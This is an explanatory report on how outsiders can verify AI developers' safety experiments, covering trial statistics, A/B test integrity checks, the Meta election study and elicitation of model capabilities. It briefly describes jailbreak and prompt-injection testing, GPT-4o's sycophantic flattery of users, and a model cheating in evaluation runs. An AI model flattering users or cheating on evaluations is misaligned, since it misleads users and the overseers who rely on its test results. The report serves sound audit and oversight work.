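# Verifying AI developers' self-reported safety experiments

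## What a developer's safety experiment is and what it means to verify one

A safety experiment is any test that an AI developer runs to support a claim about a model's dangers or its safeguards. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run many of them before releasing a model, and the results help them decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. Usually the company that built the model also designs the experiment, runs it, analyses the data and writes the public report. Verifying the experiment means confirming that it took place as the company described, that the analysis was fair, and that the company left out nothing that would change the conclusions. This is narrower than judging whether the model is safe, since an auditor could confirm every number in a report and still think that releasing the model was a mistake.

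Developers publish the results in three main places. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes how the developer tested it. A risk report, published periodically, covers all of a company's models and protections; Anthropic published one in February 2026 and another in August. Blog posts are more varied and include surveys, product studies and explanations of what went wrong.

### Five kinds of experiment

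A benchmark gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 0.58 on a virology test with image-based questions, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts.

In an attack test, people or other AI models try to make the model being tested misbehave. They may write prompts designed to get past its training to refuse (jailbreaks), or plant instructions in a web page or document that it reads while working (prompt injection). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 99.79% success rate for the model against planted instructions, up from 96.23%. A success rate depends heavily on how successes are counted. In another OpenAI test, the attacker gets several attempts and the model succeeds only if it withstands all of them, which is much harder than doing well on average.

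An uplift study is a randomised trial that measures how much people's performance at a task improves when they have access to an AI system. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined.

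In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users of a live product to one of two versions and compares the outcomes. OpenAI ran one before a 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. An impact experiment tests how a product affects the people who use it. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one as a randomised trial on chatbot use and emotional wellbeing.

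Staff surveys are the least formal of the five. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they used Claude in their daily work, and reported the answers on its website. Surveys can also support important safety conclusions. For its February risk report, the company relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, because most of the benchmarks meant to test this had become too easy for the model.

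### The statistics, in one trial

One trial can illustrate a handful of statistical terms that come up whenever an experiment compares groups of people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI chatbots help beginners with the laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site, a research organisation that does not develop AI models, led the trial. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a set of tasks. Of these, 77 could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 could use only the internet.

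The 76 are the control group, whose results show what happens without the AI. Because people were assigned at random, the two groups should differ only by chance in talent, patience and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. If people had chosen their own group, the keenest might all have chosen the AI, and the trial would have measured the effect of their keenness along with that of the AI.

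Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, where 1 would mean no difference. A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true value. Here the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices working on computer-based problems were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, so even the low end is a large effect.

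The p-value is the probability that chance would produce a result at least as favourable to the AI as the observed one if the AI made no difference. For the laboratory trial it is 0.759, or about three in four. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 proposal for common standards, sets a threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the AI has no effect.

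Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their trial had low power because so few people finished the laboratory sequence. By a rough calculation, if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference less than half the time. The trial found no statistically detectable effect (a null result), but this does not show that there was none. When the researchers later pooled the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement for a typical task, with a range that included no improvement. A developer could accurately describe these results as "no significant uplift", but many readers would take that to mean the trial had shown that AI does not help.

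### From the question to the published claim

A developer starts with a question, designs a test to answer it, runs the test, records what happened, analyses the record and finally publishes a claim. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees is a good example because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, obtained unpublished details about it and discussed them publicly.

The question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 came close to automating research, with AI research as a proxy for other fields. The design was a questionnaire. In its most important item, participants judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. In the execution, five of the 16 participants initially chose an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic contacted those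 five to clarify what they meant. The record consisted of the questionnaires and the follow-up messages, of which METR saw only summaries. The analysis was a count of the answers after the follow-ups. The published claim was "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes several links in this chain. A "below 50%" answer is compatible with a risk of 2% or of 49%. People may have been nudged towards low answers by the survey's title and wording, and by follow-ups that went only to those whose answers implied higher risk. Anthropic had also counted one of the five as a no, although that person never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR rated this a significant issue in the original version of its review, but dropped the point from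 an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

Anthropic had disclosed the five initial answers and the follow-ups in the model's system card, so a careful reader could have worried about pressure on staff. Readers could not have found the miscount, though, because it was a discrepancy between the record and the analysis. It came to light only because Anthropic described the exchange to METR in correspondence.

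A reported result has integrity when the developer planned, ran, recorded and analysed the experiment as it tells readers it did, and left out nothing relevant. By this definition, the miscount was a breach of integrity, even though it concerned one person out of 16. The coarse answer scale was not a breach, provided that Anthropic told readers about it, since they could then discount the result as they saw fit.

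### What integrity is not

The integrity of an experiment's result is separate from the honesty of the people who report it, the company's legal compliance and the safety of the model. Honesty concerns what those people believed and whether they meant to mislead. A company can file every document a statute requires and still have botched the experiment behind those documents. Careful record-keeping does not change how safe the model is.

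Validity is easier to confuse with integrity. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) divides validity into four questions: whether the measure captures the thing of interest, whether access to the AI caused the difference between the groups, whether the finding carries over to other people, tasks and settings, and whether the data are strong enough for the conclusion. An experiment can do badly on any of these and still have integrity, as long as the developer describes it accurately. The guidelines also include transparency as a principle, which concerns whether outsiders can see what the researchers did and repeat it. Outsiders need transparency to judge integrity, because they can't tell whether a developer that publishes nothing did everything properly.

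Four invented reports show where the definition draws its lines.

Suppose a developer reports that its model resisted 98% of 1,000 jailbreak attempts. Unknown to the staff, the logging software discarded every conversation above a certain length, and most of the successful attacks were long. Everyone involved is honest, but the report lacks integrity because the 98% does not describe the experiment that readers think it does. Milder versions happen in practice. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, nineteen days after publishing the model's card, to correct for a misconfiguration. The company was candid in correcting the scores, but its honest report had contained wrong numbers until then.

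Suppose a developer runs two uplift studies on the same question. One finds no uplift, and the other finds that the model doubles people's success. The developer publishes only the first, in a report where every word is true. This also fails verification, because the developer must leave out nothing relevant. Deciding what is relevant takes judgment, but a completed trial of the same question clearly is, while a pilot abandoned because a freezer broke probably isn't. This case is harder for an auditor than the faulty software, because checking the published study can't reveal the missing one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

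A third developer wants to know whether an update has made its chatbot harmful to vulnerable users. It runs a flawless A/B test of how often people press the thumbs-up button and reports the result accurately. The result has integrity, so an auditor who checked only for that would pass it. But it doesn't show that the update is safe, because user approval is the wrong thing to measure. OpenAI's GPT-4o update was a similar case. The A/B tests and most of the internal evaluations looked good, but the updated model turned out to be sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI later noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, so the sycophancy may have improved the A/B test results.

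The last developer loses half its transcripts (the full records of what the model did in each test run), fills the gaps with guesses, and concludes that the model cannot carry out a cyberattack unaided. Even if later evidence shows that this is true, the report lacks integrity. Its conclusion was right by luck, and the same procedure might give the same answer for the next model when it is false. METR's verdict on the Anthropic survey describes a similar case, though METR objected mainly to weak evidence rather than a corrupted record. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish this. METR relied instead on its own evaluations and on the model's months of public use without credible reports of the feared automation.

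### Why verification starts from the developer's own report

Before release, almost nobody outside the developer has the model. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house, and for several biology tests it used an earlier version without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores. The public cannot get that version. Outsiders who test a model after release may be testing a different system from the one the developer tested. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, independent evaluators of Claude Fable 5 found that the system refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model. The developer also has the transcripts and the discarded runs, and knows which experiments it tried.

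A developer also has a commercial interest in the result of its experiment. A bad result can delay a launch or oblige the company to add filters that block some paying customers. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. A commercial interest does not prove that developers distort their results, and they do publish some that count against them. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached its highest level of concern for cyber capability and had become harder to monitor than its predecessor. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Such admissions are some evidence of good faith, but readers cannot learn from them what else the developers found. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose audits with access to non-public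 information, graded by how much confidence each can give.

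## Whether a test on people ran as described

An auditor with access to non-public records can start by checking how an experiment ran. A comparison between randomly assigned groups of people stays fair only if each group gets the version meant for it and the developer records everyone's results in the same way. Either condition can fail without anyone noticing, because the experiment still produces a result.

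Technology companies learned to look for such faults by running many A/B tests. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022) describes how the largest companies run hundreds of experiments on millions of users every day, using software that assigns the users, collects the data and writes up the results. Nobody can inspect so many experiments by hand, so the companies rely on automatic checks. The same checks work for a developer testing a new version of a chatbot, and an auditor can ask to see the results of those checks.

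### Counting the people

The simplest check compares the number of people in each group with the number planned. Suppose a developer tests a new chatbot on 100,000 users and plans to give half of them the old version and half the new one. The data arrive with 50,600 people in the old group and 49,400 in the new one. That looks close to an even split, but a chi-squared test can show whether chance is a plausible explanation. For each group, take the difference between the actual and the expected count, square it, divide by the expected count, and add the results:

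χ² = (50,600 − 50,000)² / 50,000 + (49,400 − 50,000)² / 50,000 = 7.2 + 7.2 = 14.4

If the assignment and data collection were working, a value this large would turn up in about one in 6,700 experiments (p ≈ 0.00015). The developer therefore has a sample ratio mismatch, a difference between planned and observed group sizes too large to put down to chance. Detecting it requires the number of users as well as the percentages. With 1,000 users split in the same proportion, 506 to 494, χ² would be only 0.144, and chance would produce a gap at least that big about 70% of the time.

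According to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, the company's software hides the results of every A/B test until the test passes this check. A test fails if the p-value is below 0.0005. That threshold is strict enough to keep false alarms rare, and the invented chatbot test would still fail. Hiding the results also stops people from deciding whether a mismatch matters based on whether they like the outcome.

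A test of 100,000 people may have to be set aside because about 1,200 are missing, since the missing people are rarely a random selection. A team at MSN, Microsoft's news site, tested a rotating display of stories with 16 cards instead of 12. Engagement appeared to fall, and the check showed a mismatch. The extra cards had engaged some readers so much that a filter classified those readers as bots and removed them from the data. Once Microsoft fixed the problem, the results showed that the 16-card version increased engagement.

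Missing people matter even more when the outcome is rare, as serious harms usually are. Suppose that 2% of users in each group of the chatbot test report a harmful conversation, so the update looks harmless. In the new group, that is 988 people out of 49,400. If none of the 1,200 missing people had a harmful conversation, the true rate is slightly under 2%. If all of them did, it is 4.3%. Both extremes are unlikely, but people who have a bad experience with a product are among the most likely to leave early. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide on the website of Lukas Vermeer, who made a tool for detecting mismatches, explains how to calculate these best and worst cases and notes that the range is often too wide to be useful. In that case, the developer has to find the cause and repair the data, or run the test again.

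### Where people go missing

Fabijan and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments*, compare a mismatch to a fever, which many different illnesses can cause. They draw on experience with more than 25 products at four software companies and group the causes mainly by the stage at which they arise. *Taxonomy Of Causes*, another guide on Vermeer's site, gives examples.

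The software may put people in the wrong groups during assignment. One system sorted users into 1,000 small buckets and divided the buckets among the versions being tested, but a bug left the control group one bucket short. The bug was mostly harmless because the users in the missing bucket were no different from anyone else.

Faults during execution tend to do more damage, because the product itself often causes them. A version that crashes may lose the record of the people it crashed for. In one real test, the control group had 9,463 visitors and the group with a new web page had 7,681. The groups bought at almost the same rate, 2.48% and 2.51%, but the new page took about five seconds longer to load, which interfered with the tracking. If the missing visitors had given up and bought nothing, the apparent improvement of about 1% was really a fall of about 18%. A slower chatbot could lose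 impatient users in the same way.

When the company processes its logs, a bot filter like the one at MSN can delete real people, or software can fail to match records from different sources. During analysis, the usual cause is a badly chosen filter. Suppose a developer adds a warning to its chatbot and wants to study only the people who needed it. If it selects everyone who saw the warning, it will find almost nobody in the control group, which had no warning. It needs to select people by something that happened in both groups, such as asking the kind of question that triggers the warning.

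The pattern of the mismatch helps locate the cause. If only people with an old browser are missing, the new version may not work in that browser. If the mismatch disappears when analysts remove a filter, the filter is probably the cause. If many unrelated experiments have mismatches at once, the problem is likely in the system they share.

Published figures on how often mismatches occur are few and old. Fabijan and colleagues found them in about 6% of a year's experiments at Microsoft. Researchers at LinkedIn wrote in the late 2010s that about 10% of the company's triggered experiments, which count only users who reached the changed part of the product, "used to suffer" from the problem. Both companies had already spent years removing the causes, so firms with newer systems could easily do worse. If a developer reports no mismatches across hundreds of A/B tests, an auditor should ask whether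 it checked for them.

### Faults that a head count can miss

Groups of the right size can still differ in other ways. An A/A test can check for this by giving both groups the same version, so any real difference between them must come from the experimental system. At the usual 0.05 threshold, about 5% of A/A tests should show a significant difference by chance. If 15% do, the system is producing too many false positives. A/A tests can also expose small, persistent errors in assignment. By a rough calculation, a single test would need about 12 million users for the missing bucket to trigger Microsoft's alarm, but the same small shortfall across many tests would reveal the error. A/A tests cannot detect a fault caused by the new version itself, such as slow loading, because neither group receives that version.

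Earlier experiments can also affect the results of later ones, which is known as carry-over. Suppose a developer tries an irritating version of its chatbot on half its users, and some of them lose interest. If the next experiment uses the same two halves, one group starts out less enthusiastic, and the developer may blame the new version for the difference. Randomly reassigning users to groups for each experiment largely prevents this. An auditor can look for carry-over by comparing the groups' behaviour in the weeks before the experiment began, when it should not have differed.

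Interference is harder to remove. Larsen and colleagues explain that most analyses of A/B tests assume a person's outcome does not depend on which version other people received. That assumption fails if students in the AI group of a classroom trial pass on what the chatbot told them. The control students then do better than they would have on their own, and the measured effect shrinks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing units of assignment that match how people influence each other, such as whole classes. This makes the estimate less precise, because 40 classes of 25 students usually provide much less information than 1,000 students assigned one by one.

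Assigning classes doesn't help when the effect spreads through a whole society. If chatbots changed how a country argues about politics, the change would affect people in the control group too. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes this point about social media, where trials tend to find small, conflicting or null results. A developer that finds no effect on individual users has therefore learned little about effects on society.

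The last common fault is uneven dropout, which METR (2026) encountered in a trial of whether AI speeds up experienced programmers. The 57 programmers described each task they planned to do, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. Some were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If people gave up on the tasks that were slowest without AI, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was.

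Between 30% and 50% of the programmers also said they had held back some tasks before assignment because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. The two sets of tasks were still comparable, but both had too few of the tasks where programmers expected AI to help most. An auditor could find the abandoned tasks by counting how many each group completed, but could not find tasks that were never submitted this way. METR learned about those by asking the programmers. Programmers who had also taken part in an earlier METR trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR described its data as unreliable, said the real benefit was probably larger, and began to redesign the study.

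### What goes wrong in uplift studies

Uplift studies can have all of these problems, along with some that drug trials seldom face. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such studies. One expected much more cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group usually has no way to get the drug. In an uplift study, someone in the control group can open a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, adds that search engines increasingly include AI answers, so participants may use AI without meaning to.

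When people in the control group use AI, the AI usually looks less helpful than it is. Suppose access to a model doubles people's success rate at a dangerous task, from 10% to 20%, and 30% of the control group secretly use it. The control group's success rate rises to 13%, and the study finds a 1.5-fold improvement instead of a twofold one. This error makes the model look less dangerous, so the developer has little commercial reason to look for it.

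Hong and colleagues made a serious attempt to prevent prohibited AI use in their laboratory trial. They supplied the participants' laptops and blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network, along with email and messaging. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Excluding them did not change any conclusion, but the survey could only identify people willing to confess. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested an amnesty after the study, in which people can admit to breaking the rules without penalty and researchers can then exclude their data.

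The model may also change during the study. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name had not changed. The provider had updated it, and the researchers no longer had access to the earlier version. An update that reaches only some participants gives people in the same group different treatments. If it reaches everyone at once, the comparison can still be fair, but the study measures the effect of a changing product. This happened openly in Hong and colleagues' trial, where the AI group got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The result therefore describes access to leading models during the summer of 2025, and nobody can attribute it to any one of them. Researchers can avoid the problem if the developer guarantees a fixed version for the length of the study. A developer studying its own model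 should know which version people used.

People with access to AI may also barely use it. In the same trial, usage ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and two people in the AI group left within 48 hours without trying the tools. Researchers can analyse only those who followed the instructions, but this can undo the benefits of random assignment, since the people who persist in one group may differ from those who persist in the other. Hong and colleagues reported this kind of analysis alongside one of everyone assigned, and the two would leave different impressions if reported alone. Among everyone assigned, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished all the tasks early, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025).

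Comparing group sizes is a weak check for trials this small. The 153 participants would have had to split about 99 to 54 before Microsoft's check flagged a problem. An auditor of a small trial should instead follow each person from assignment to analysis. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 12 people in the control group and 13 in the AI group dropped out or missed too many sessions, which looks reassuring. The auditor would also want to know their backgrounds and reasons, because different kinds of people may have left each group even though the numbers were similar.

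Hong and colleagues also made their assignment of participants to groups unusually easy to check. An independent statistician used a program that drew its random numbers from a public service run by the US standards agency NIST, at times the researchers had registered beforehand. This meant the researchers could not predict the numbers or redraw until they got a convenient split. Anyone with the list of participants can rerun the published program to see whether it produces the same groups.

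The researchers could not hide from participants whether they had AI, and participants' expectations may have affected how hard they tried. To keep the people judging the work from knowing, two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups together before other staff assessed them. After the trial had ended, but before the analysts knew who was in which group, the researchers cut the yield required for success in one task to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received too little material to reach it. The same change would be more suspect if made after the analysts found out, so an auditor needs the date of each amendment and the date on which the groups became known.

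### The Meta election study

A dispute over an experiment on Facebook shows how a study can pass most of these checks and still give readers the wrong idea of what it compared. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues studied whether the algorithms that choose what people see had affected their attitudes during the 2020 US election. They published the experiment in *Science* in July 2023, as part of a collaboration between outside academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

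*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers recruited American adults in August 2020 through invitations at the top of their feeds. Participants agreed to share data about their activity and received five surveys. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the control group kept the usual algorithm. The researchers expected the chronological feed to reduce political polarisation, knowledge of the campaign and political participation.

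They found no statistically significant difference in any of the three. The chronological feed did change what people saw on Facebook, cutting exposure to uncivil content by almost half and increasing the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. That share was therefore about 41% lower under the usual algorithm than in the chronological feed. The researchers concluded that algorithms "may not be the root cause" of trends such as growing polarisation.

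However, Meta altered the usual algorithm for much of that time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the experiment. These temporary "break-glass" measures aimed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. The *Science* paper did not report them. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that began on 3 November and overlapped with the experiment. They argued that the changes could account for a considerable part of the algorithm's apparent advantage.

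Suppose the changes reduced untrustworthy content in the control group by 24% from 3 November onwards and did not affect the chronological feed. Without the changes, by a rough calculation, the algorithm would have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41%. On these assumptions, the original finding is smaller but still holds. The 24% figure is uncertain, however. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that they defined untrustworthy sources differently from the original study, that the two periods do not match exactly, and that a surge in election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

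Guess and colleagues replied that the emergency changes affected how far their results generalise, but not whether the results were valid. They seem to be right about statistical validity, because both groups lived through the same election, random assignment kept them comparable, and the difference between the two feeds during those three months was real. Guess and colleagues had also written that a different ranking system might have given different results. But readers could not tell from the paper that the ranking system had changed, and its conclusion was about social media algorithms in general. The omission was therefore a failure of integrity, even if every figure in the paper is correct.

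*Science* published the critics' letter together with an editorial because its editors thought the original conclusions needed a more prominent caveat, according to the Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. A later critique, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, says that none of the original publications from Meta's collaborations with academics explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Nothing in this record shows that Meta made the changes to influence the research. Bagchi and colleagues worry that a platform could do so if it knew researchers were studying it, since platforms do not have to register significant changes to their algorithms.

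Comparing a dated log of changes to Facebook's ranking system with the dates of the experiment would have revealed the overlap at once. A daily chart of untrustworthy content in each group would then have indicated how much the overlap mattered. Bagchi and colleagues had neither, and the exact timing of most of the 63 changes was still not public when they wrote. Counting the participants or running an A/A test before the experiment would not have exposed the problem. Registering the study in advance did not help, because the researchers registered their own plans and not Meta's. Appointing an academic, Michael Wagner, to observe and evaluate the collaboration was not enough either. He criticised Meta's influence over the collaboration's agenda but called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent".

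An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake. If it compares a new chatbot with its current one for a month and adjusts the current one's safety filters halfway through, it has changed the chatbot its control group uses.

### What to request

Published reports seldom contain enough detail to check any of this. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that model cards often do not even reveal whether participants had a day or a week for the task. An auditor should therefore ask for the following records in their original form, with an audit trail showing any later edits:

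- The experimental plan and every amendment, with the date of each and the date on which anyone first saw results by group.
- The assignment program, its random seed and the full list of participants under coded names, so that the auditor can regenerate the groups.
- The number of people assigned, exposed to each version, recorded and analysed, broken down by group and by day, with a reason for every exclusion.
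- The result of the sample ratio check, the system's recent A/A tests, and the explanation the developer found for any earlier mismatches.
- A list of other experiments on the same users, both at the time and in the preceding months, and a comparison of the groups' behaviour before the experiment started.
- A log of what each group received on each day, including the exact model version, standing instructions, safety filters and tools, together with any other changes to the product.
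- Usage records for both groups, including blocked attempts by the control group to reach AI tools, and the wording and answers of any survey about rule-breaking.
- Daily results for each group, and a log of crashes, outages and lost data to set beside them.
- For work that people graded, a record of who knew which participants had AI, and from what date.

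## Whether the model was tested in a way that fits the claim

Benchmarks and most attack tests have no participants who could drop out or end up in the wrong group, so their more common flaw is that the developer tested a different system from the one its claim is about. A score of 62%, for example, is a result for one version of a model with particular instructions, tools, computing budget and scoring rule. If the developer changes any of these, it needs a reason to think the old score still applies.

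### One model, many scores

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows that the amount of computation a model uses can by itself change a test result a great deal. Anyone can download and run gpt-oss-120b, and a short instruction sets how long it reasons before answering. At the low setting it solved 47.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, and at the high setting it solved 62.4%. On a 2024 mathematics contest, its score rose from 56.3% to 95.8%. A safety report that gave only the low-setting scores would be accurate, but it would understate what the model can do for any user who chooses the high setting.

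The number of attempts matters too. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. The 10% figure suits a claim about an agent that has to get things right the first time, while the 65% figure suits a claim about an attacker who can keep trying. A test with too few attempts may miss a rare ability. OpenAI reported in GPT-5's system card that an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, had solved one simulated network attack once in 30 attempts, after failing all 16 attempts in a previous round. If the true success rate is one in 30, all 16 attempts would fail about 58% of the time.

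The software used to run a model can affect its score more than switching to a new model does. In November 2025, METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, meaning the length of task (in skilled human time) that the model completes half the time. The result was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own software for running agents, but less than an hour in a preliminary test with OpenAI's Codex software on a slightly different set of tasks. The previous model, GPT-5, had scored 2 hours 17 minutes. The scoring rule can matter even more. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated.

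Even the test can change while keeping its name. The gpt-oss card gives an average human score of 40% on a virology test. GPT-5's card gives a median expert score of 22.1% on that test, because the test's makers had switched to a harder format in which a question can have several right answers. The two models' scores in these cards therefore come from different versions of the test and can't be compared directly.

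Results can also depend on which version of the model the developer tested. Companies often test a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risk, tried both versions of GPT-5. On long tasks, the ordinary version refused every prompt, so only the helpful-only version could reveal any ability. But on a fixed set of questions about human pathogens, the ordinary version scored 53.7% and the helpful-only version 42.9%. OpenAI does not explain the gap, and the two versions dated from different weeks in July. A developer that tested only the helpful-only version, thinking this was the cautious choice, would have understated the model's knowledge.

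Versions can also change during an evaluation. METR received one version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI confirmed that the second was final. A day later, it warned that a bug might have affected that version and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR based its main results on data collected after the warning, but a less careful evaluator could have published results for a version that nobody would use.

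An auditor should ask for the full configuration of every run, including a digital fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so a match with the released model would show that the tested and released weights are the same. The auditor also needs to compare the instructions, tools and safety filters, which the fingerprint doesn't cover. In the GPT-5 tests of dangerous capabilities, for example, OpenAI let the model write at greater length than it could for customers, and noted that this can change the scores. That is a sensible way to find the model's limits, but a poor way to support a claim about how the product behaves in ordinary use.

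### When a developer does not try hard enough

Elicitation is the effort made to get a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Under-elicitation means making too little of this effort, so that the model scores lower than it could. This usually makes the model look safer, because claims about dangerous abilities tend to rest on failures. Carrying out a cyberattack in a test shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have lacked a tool, given up early or put the answer in the wrong format. Users can fix those last three problems after release. OpenAI acknowledges in both cards that its results are probably lower bounds, but ruling out a danger requires an upper bound.

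AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 post by Zach Stein-Perlman, gives three cases that show how large the gap could be. In the first, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 3.7 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and they scored 0.21 and 0.24. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same part, so the difference between the two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests. In the second, outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, and performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. In the third, Google DeepMind recalculated its own score on an AI research test to allow for several attempts, which raised it from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

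The post describes its examples as cherry-picked, so they can't show how common the problem was. Anthropic had also cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. DeepMind's change was to the scoring rule, although it addresses the same concern. The Meta case is the most instructive of the three because, according to the post, the model did not have dangerous cyber abilities even after the improvement, so Meta's conclusion was right only by luck.

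An auditor can judge whether a developer tried hard enough by plotting the score against the computing budget. If the score is still climbing when the budget runs out, the test has not reached the model's limit. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget to that point, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. An auditor can also read the failed runs to work out why they failed. METR found seven tasks that were faulty or unfair, and removing them raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR acknowledged that reviewing only failures can only push an estimate upwards. An upward bias is reasonable for a safety claim, as long as readers know about it.

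Tests by two teams using different methods are a stronger check than tests by either team alone, since people rarely notice tricks they haven't thought of. But outside teams are often short of time and computing power, and for some experiments they cannot compete with the developer.

### The gpt-oss review

When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025, it wanted to know whether a malicious user could modify gpt-oss-120b until it reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. "High" is the company's term for a level of danger that calls for extra safeguards. The question mattered because a company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies could run such large experiments. OpenAI therefore asked outsiders for a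 methodology review, in which they assess how a developer ran its tests without repeating them.

The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. According to METR, the reviewers first received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the data and tasks, and transcripts. The draft's results and the transcripts came from an older model, o4-mini. The reviewers also questioned OpenAI's researchers in a meeting, which lasted an hour according to the model card. OpenAI then took the advice into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b. METR read the published paper, but its list of what it saw includes no transcripts from gpt-oss-120b. The reviewers could therefore improve the design of the decisive experiments but not confirm that OpenAI had carried them out as described.

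OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Suggestions had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, relate to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it, and OpenAI did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than those in OpenAI's own scenario. A time limit makes sense just before a launch, but it rules out recommendations to fix flaws that need more time, and those flaws may be the most serious.

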